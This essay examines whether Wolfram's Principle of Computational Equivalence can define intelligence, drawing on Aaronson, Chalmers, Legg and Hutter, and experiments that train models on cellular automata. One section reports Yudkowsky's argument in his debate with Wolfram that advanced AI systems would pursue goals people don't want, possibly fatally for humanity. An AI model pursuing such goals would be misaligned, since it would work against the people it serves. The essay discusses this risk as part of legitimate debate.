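In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), Wolfram imagines a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on a planet. It sends a probe, the patterns change, and it sends another. If the spacecraft then visited Earth, it might have a similar exchange with a mobile phone tower. Both exchanges are physical processes, and the Principle of Computational Equivalence implies that they are equally sophisticated. Wolfram concludes that people who call what happens on Earth intelligent should say the same of the swirls. He describes technology as finding processes in the world and using them for human purposes.

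Stephen Wolfram describes differences between minds as distances in the "ruliad", his name for the combined result of all possible computations. The distance between two minds is the computational work needed to translate between their ways of computing. He places other people's minds mostly nearby, dogs farther away and the weather farther still. In *Q&A about Future of Science and Technology*, he guesses that minds similar to ours are so rare that people are unlikely to find another in the universe. This is speculation, because he gives no measured distance for any pair of minds.

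### Pictures from altered networks

In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (2023), Wolfram tried to illustrate the idea of an alien mind by altering a neural network that draws pictures from captions. The network had 391 modules and nearly a billion weights, and he prompted it for a cat in a party hat. Setting all the weights in one module to zero sometimes changed only the cat's expression, but zeroing other modules made the cat disappear or turned the picture into noise.

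He also left the network intact and varied the 2,304 numbers that specify what it draws. He found a small "cat island" of recognisable pictures around the values for the cat, and estimates it fills about one part in 10⁶⁰⁰ of the whole space. Most of the rest is what he calls interconcept space, which is full of structured images that people have no words for.

Wolfram suggests that some of these images may have a rich, meaningful structure that people can't yet describe, which is possible but which he didn't test. Unfamiliar images alone don't show that the network sees the world in its own way, because a cracked camera lens produces them too. It would be better evidence if the altered network used the strange forms for something, such as telling objects apart. The experiment also stays close to human minds, as Wolfram acknowledges, because the network learned from pictures people had put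 on the web.

In the *Q&A*, Wolfram says that a network with random weights carries out computation as sophisticated as that of a trained one. The only difference is that people set up the trained network to match human ways of thinking.

### Bigger brains and the choice of questions

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram describes minds partly by their limits, arguing that brains and neural networks do something distinctly weaker than general computation. A human brain takes in data from a few million sensors, holds perhaps five to seven items in working memory, and reduces everything to a single stream of decisions. It copes with an irreducible world by exploiting pockets of reducibility, which it labels with words and concepts.

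On this account, a larger brain could use more concepts than the roughly 30,000 common words of a human language, and could build more layers of abstraction. But a system without any of the restrictions would do more computation, and would be more like an ordinary process in nature than "a mind like ours".

This is hard to reconcile with his 2002 guess that only specifically human details could distinguish human intelligence. Turning a large amount of input into a few useful decisions is a general ability that cats also have. The 2025 essay therefore provides much of what a definition would need to include cats and exclude the weather.

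Wolfram still holds that human history determines which of the countless possible computations matter. According to Masters of Automation, he estimates that people have published about four million theorems, a tiny part of all possible mathematics. In *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) applies the point to recent AI successes in mathematics. He finds AI very useful for connecting results from millions of papers, but argues that great mathematics depends on which questions people ask, and that human imagination guides that choice.

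His search for landmarks in the proof of his Boolean axiom gives this some support, because the equations that the program used most meant almost nothing to mathematicians. But the Principle gives no reason why a program couldn't choose good questions. People may remain the judges of which mathematics interests them, but a program might still predict those interests well.

### Efficiency and the work of the encoding

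Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, reviewed *A New Kind of Science* in 2002 and argued more generally in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that two systems may be able to compute the same things in principle and still differ enormously in the time and memory they need. For example, a table with a reply to every possible conversation could pass for a person, but even for conversations of 1,000 tokens, it would need far more entries than the universe could store. A person's ability to hold such a conversation is impressive because it requires only a brain of ordinary size.

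Universality does not account for this difference. It also concerns what a system could do with the right starting state, whereas people judge intelligence by what a system actually does. Melanie Mitchell, who reviewed the book for *Science* in 2002, made this point in *Complexity* (2009). She was willing to suppose that her brain and that of the tiny worm *C. elegans* are both roughly universal, but she did not accept that the computations they actually carry out are equally sophisticated.

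Wolfram has a partial answer on efficiency, because Neary and Woods proved that rule 110 can run any program with only a polynomial slowdown. No comparable result exists for the weather. Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and colleagues proved in 2021 that an ideal fluid can simulate a Turing machine, but they designed the curved space it flows through for that purpose. Their proof doesn't show that the Earth's atmosphere, which is viscous and full of random disturbances, can do the same.

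The other difficulty is that the encoding can do all the computing. MathWorld's *Principle of Computational Equivalence* concludes that computation is "simply a question of translating inputs and outputs" between systems. Aaronson gives the example of a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. Someone translates the board position into a state of the water, lets it fall, and translates the result into a move. Aaronson conjectures that any program that plays chess with the waterfall's help could play equally well without it, using similar time and memory. If so, the translator is working out the moves without any help from the water.

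Rule 90 shows how the person reading a computation's output can end up doing part of the computation. Suppose that each input bit sets the colours of its own group of starting cells. Every later cell is then either constant or the XOR of some of the inputs, possibly inverted, so no cell gives the AND of two inputs. Someone who reads two cells and combines them with AND can get the right answer, but that person has then done the step that rule 90 couldn't do with this encoding.

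Cook's proof for rule 110 passes this test, because the encoder writes down the program and its data without running them, and the gliders carry out the computation. A later proof, for a Turing machine with two states and three colours, was more contentious. In 2007 Wolfram offered $25,000 for a proof of whether the machine is universal, and Alex Smith, a student in Birmingham, won by proving that it is. His proof fills the endless tape with a pattern that never repeats, and the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that some of the computational power might come from the pattern. Two systems that aren't universal can be universal together. For example, a machine with two stacks, which are memories where only the top item can be reached, can imitate any Turing machine, although a machine with only one stack isn't universal.

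### Systems of intermediate power

Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that there are intermediate levels of computational power, although the Principle allows for almost nothing between obviously simple processes and those at the highest level. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed problems that no program can solve, but whose answers would still not be enough to solve the halting problem. Klaus Sutner later showed that cellular automata can also have intermediate power.

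Wolfram replies that all the known examples have very intricate rules. He also argues that only the part of their behaviour identified as output is too restricted for universality, while almost every other part is universal. The reply is reasonable, because the Principle allows exceptions and mathematicians built these systems to be exceptions. But it makes equivalence less useful as a test of intelligence, because a system would count as equal to a general-purpose computer based on what happens inside it, even if nobody could use its output for general computing.

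Cosma Shalizi's review, posted in 2005, was mainly about originality and credit. He argued that researchers already knew simple rules could produce complex behaviour, and that the book's main new result, the universality of rule 110, was Cook's. These complaints bear more on Wolfram's reputation than on whether the Principle is true.

### Whether a rock computes everything

If any system can count as any computation under a suitable description, we learn nothing about the weather by calling it a computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that ordinary physical objects meet the usual criteria for implementing every finite automaton. For example, a rock is never in exactly the same state twice, so we can label its state in the first second "1", in the next second "111" and in the third "11001". Under these labels, the rock has passed through the first three rows of rule 30.

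David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system must also be one that would have made the correct transitions from other states. A system that implements rule 30, for example, would have produced the correct next row if its row had been 101. The labels don't determine what would have followed a row that never occurred.

Chalmers found that this requirement is still too weak by itself. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that never repeats a state) and a dial that stays wherever it is set. Each dial setting can stand for a different starting state of an automaton, and the clock can mark the time. If each combination of dial setting and time is labelled with the state the automaton would then be in, the object meets the requirement for any automaton that takes no input.

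He therefore also required each part of the computation to correspond to a separate physical part. A row of 100 cells needs 100 physical parts, each of which must change in response to its neighbours as the rule specifies. A computer running rule 30 meets this requirement, but a rock doesn't.

Wolfram can accept Chalmers's answer. The atmosphere has many parts that affect one another, so it implements a computation that describes moving air, but not the one a brain carries out. Chalmers thinks that having a mind depends on implementing the right kind of organisation, and the Principle doesn't imply that two equally sophisticated systems are organised alike. For example, a universal computer running a sorting program isn't playing chess, even though it could run a chess program.

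### Intelligence as achieving goals

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that doesn't mention human beings. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Its score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to be at most 1. K is Kolmogorov complexity, so environments with shorter descriptions count for more. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe.

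A game with two levers and 100 rounds illustrates what this measures. In one environment only the left lever gives a reward, and in the other only the right one does. The two environments have equal weight. One player follows the first 100 cells of rule 30's centre column, pulling left for each of the 52 black cells and right for each of the 48 white ones.

| Way of playing | Reward per round if left pays | Reward per round if right pays | Average |
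|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Follow rule 30 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Start with left, switch if it doesn't pay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

Rule 30 does by far the most elaborate computation but scores no better than the player who always pulls left, because the column doesn't depend on the rewards. The third player's rule is trivial, but it responds to what happens. Wolfram's fluid would also do badly. It minimises the same quantity whatever anyone rewards, and an observer would have to decide which of its movements counted as pulling a lever.

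This definition also separates trained networks from random ones without comparing either with people. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, wins games that a copy with random weights would lose, and anyone can confirm this from the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Wolfram's view that only resemblance to human thought distinguishes a trained network from a scrambled one.

Nobody can compute an exact score under Legg and Hutter's definition, because no general procedure can compute K. K also depends on the choice of programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an awkward choice can give a sensible agent a score close to the minimum. The score measures performance, so a high score wouldn't show that a system has experiences.

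### Wolfram and Yudkowsky

Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky also discussed whether goals are real features of a system when they debated on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in November 2024. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued that advanced systems would pursue outcomes that people don't want and that humanity might not survive. Wolfram accepted that there were risks but questioned whether the systems would necessarily develop such goals. He put more weight on how little anyone can predict about what a computation will do.

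A process can have a predictable outcome even if its details are unpredictable. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky observed that he couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's moves in a game of chess but could predict that Kasparov would win. In Wolfram's terms, the win is a pocket of reducibility. Irreducibility is therefore no reason to doubt that a system has goals.

Wolfram's account of purpose supports the same conclusion. In the *Q&A*, he says that people can explain any process by its mechanism or by a purpose, and that sometimes one explanation is much simpler. Saying that a cat grabbed a mouse because it wanted to eat it is easier than describing the electrical activity in the cat's brain. Researchers can test whether a purpose-based explanation works for an AI system by blocking its usual route to an outcome and checking whether it finds another. If it keeps doing so, they can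 predict its behaviour from the purpose, whatever they call it. The test doesn't establish what goals future systems will have, so it doesn't settle Yudkowsky's forecast.

### What people have obtained from simple programs

If the computational universe is full of alien intelligence, people might expect to be able to use some of it. Wolfram gives the example of using rule 30 to generate random numbers. In 1985 he also proposed using it for encryption, with the starting row as the secret key. In 1991 Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed that an attacker who knew enough of the output could recover keys of 300 to 500 bits on a small computer. Their attack ran rule 30 sideways, as in Jen's proof. In both uses people wanted rule 30 for its irregularity, which doesn't require anything like thought.

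In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Shiyang Zhang, Aakash Patel and colleagues trained small language models, each on the output of a different elementary cellular automaton. They then tested how well the models could learn pattern-based reasoning puzzles and predict chess moves. Models trained on complex rules, which fall between order and apparent randomness, generally did better than models trained on uniform or repetitive ones. Highly chaotic rules often gave poorer results too.

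Zhang, Patel and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity, but their results support a narrower claim. A model can predict an all-white pattern without learning anything, so even modest practice at finding structure should give other models an advantage. The models also needed further training on the puzzles and on chess before they could do either. The results fit awkwardly with the Principle too, under which classes 3 and 4 are equally sophisticated, because it can't explain why models would learn more from one than the other.

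Finzi and colleagues offer an explanation in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They measured how much structure a learner with limited computing power could extract from different automata. The learner extracted little from rule 30, whose output looked like noise to it, and much more from rule 54, which has moving structures that interact.

Researchers have since tried the idea on a larger scale. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Peter Bloem trained models on random data passed through randomly weighted networks. The models could then predict kinds of sequences they had never seen, and they learned real data faster. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Dan Lee, Seungwook Han and colleagues trained language models on 164 million tokens generated by automata whose rules were small random neural networks, before training them on any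 text. The models then predicted text up to 6 per cent better and learned up to 1.6 times faster. Training on the automata's patterns also prepared them better than training on a larger amount of ordinary text.

The most useful level of complexity depended on the subject the model learned later, with simpler patterns helping more with computer code. Training on the patterns probably helped overall because each one follows a hidden rule that the model has to work out from the earlier rows, and a similar skill is useful for text. The model acquires this skill by training on the automata's patterns, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the automata have it themselves.

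### Self-replicating programs from random code

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google removed even the training target. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. The programs used a language with ten instructions, which move two heads along a tape, change a byte, copy a byte from one head to the other, or repeat a loop. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random program has two or three instructions on average and usually does very little.

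The experiment repeated this procedure:

1. Pick two programs at random and join them into one tape of 128 bytes.
2. Run the tape as a program. Because code and data share it, the program can overwrite itself or its partner.
3. Cut the tape in half and return both halves to the population.

No program received a score. Little changed for a long time, but in about 40 per cent of runs a program that copied itself appeared within 16,000 rounds, and its copies quickly took over. Self-replicators arose even without random mutations, because the programs were already rewriting one another. They also arose in some other languages, including the machine code of a real processor, but not in one very minimal language.

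Replication can begin without a designer or a goal, although von Neumann had to design his self-reproducing automaton. Once copying starts, natural selection begins, because programs that copy themselves better become more common. People can read these programs because their essential part is a loop that copies a byte, moves the heads and repeats.

An observer could accurately say that a replicator's purpose is to make copies, but the copying loop explains its behaviour just as briefly. The replicators would score poorly by Legg and Hutter's standard, since they only make copies and cannot learn to do anything else. Brains evolved from replicators on Earth after billions of years in a far richer environment. The experiment shows that such a process can start easily in a computer, but the programs it produced are closer to the first copying molecules than to an animal.
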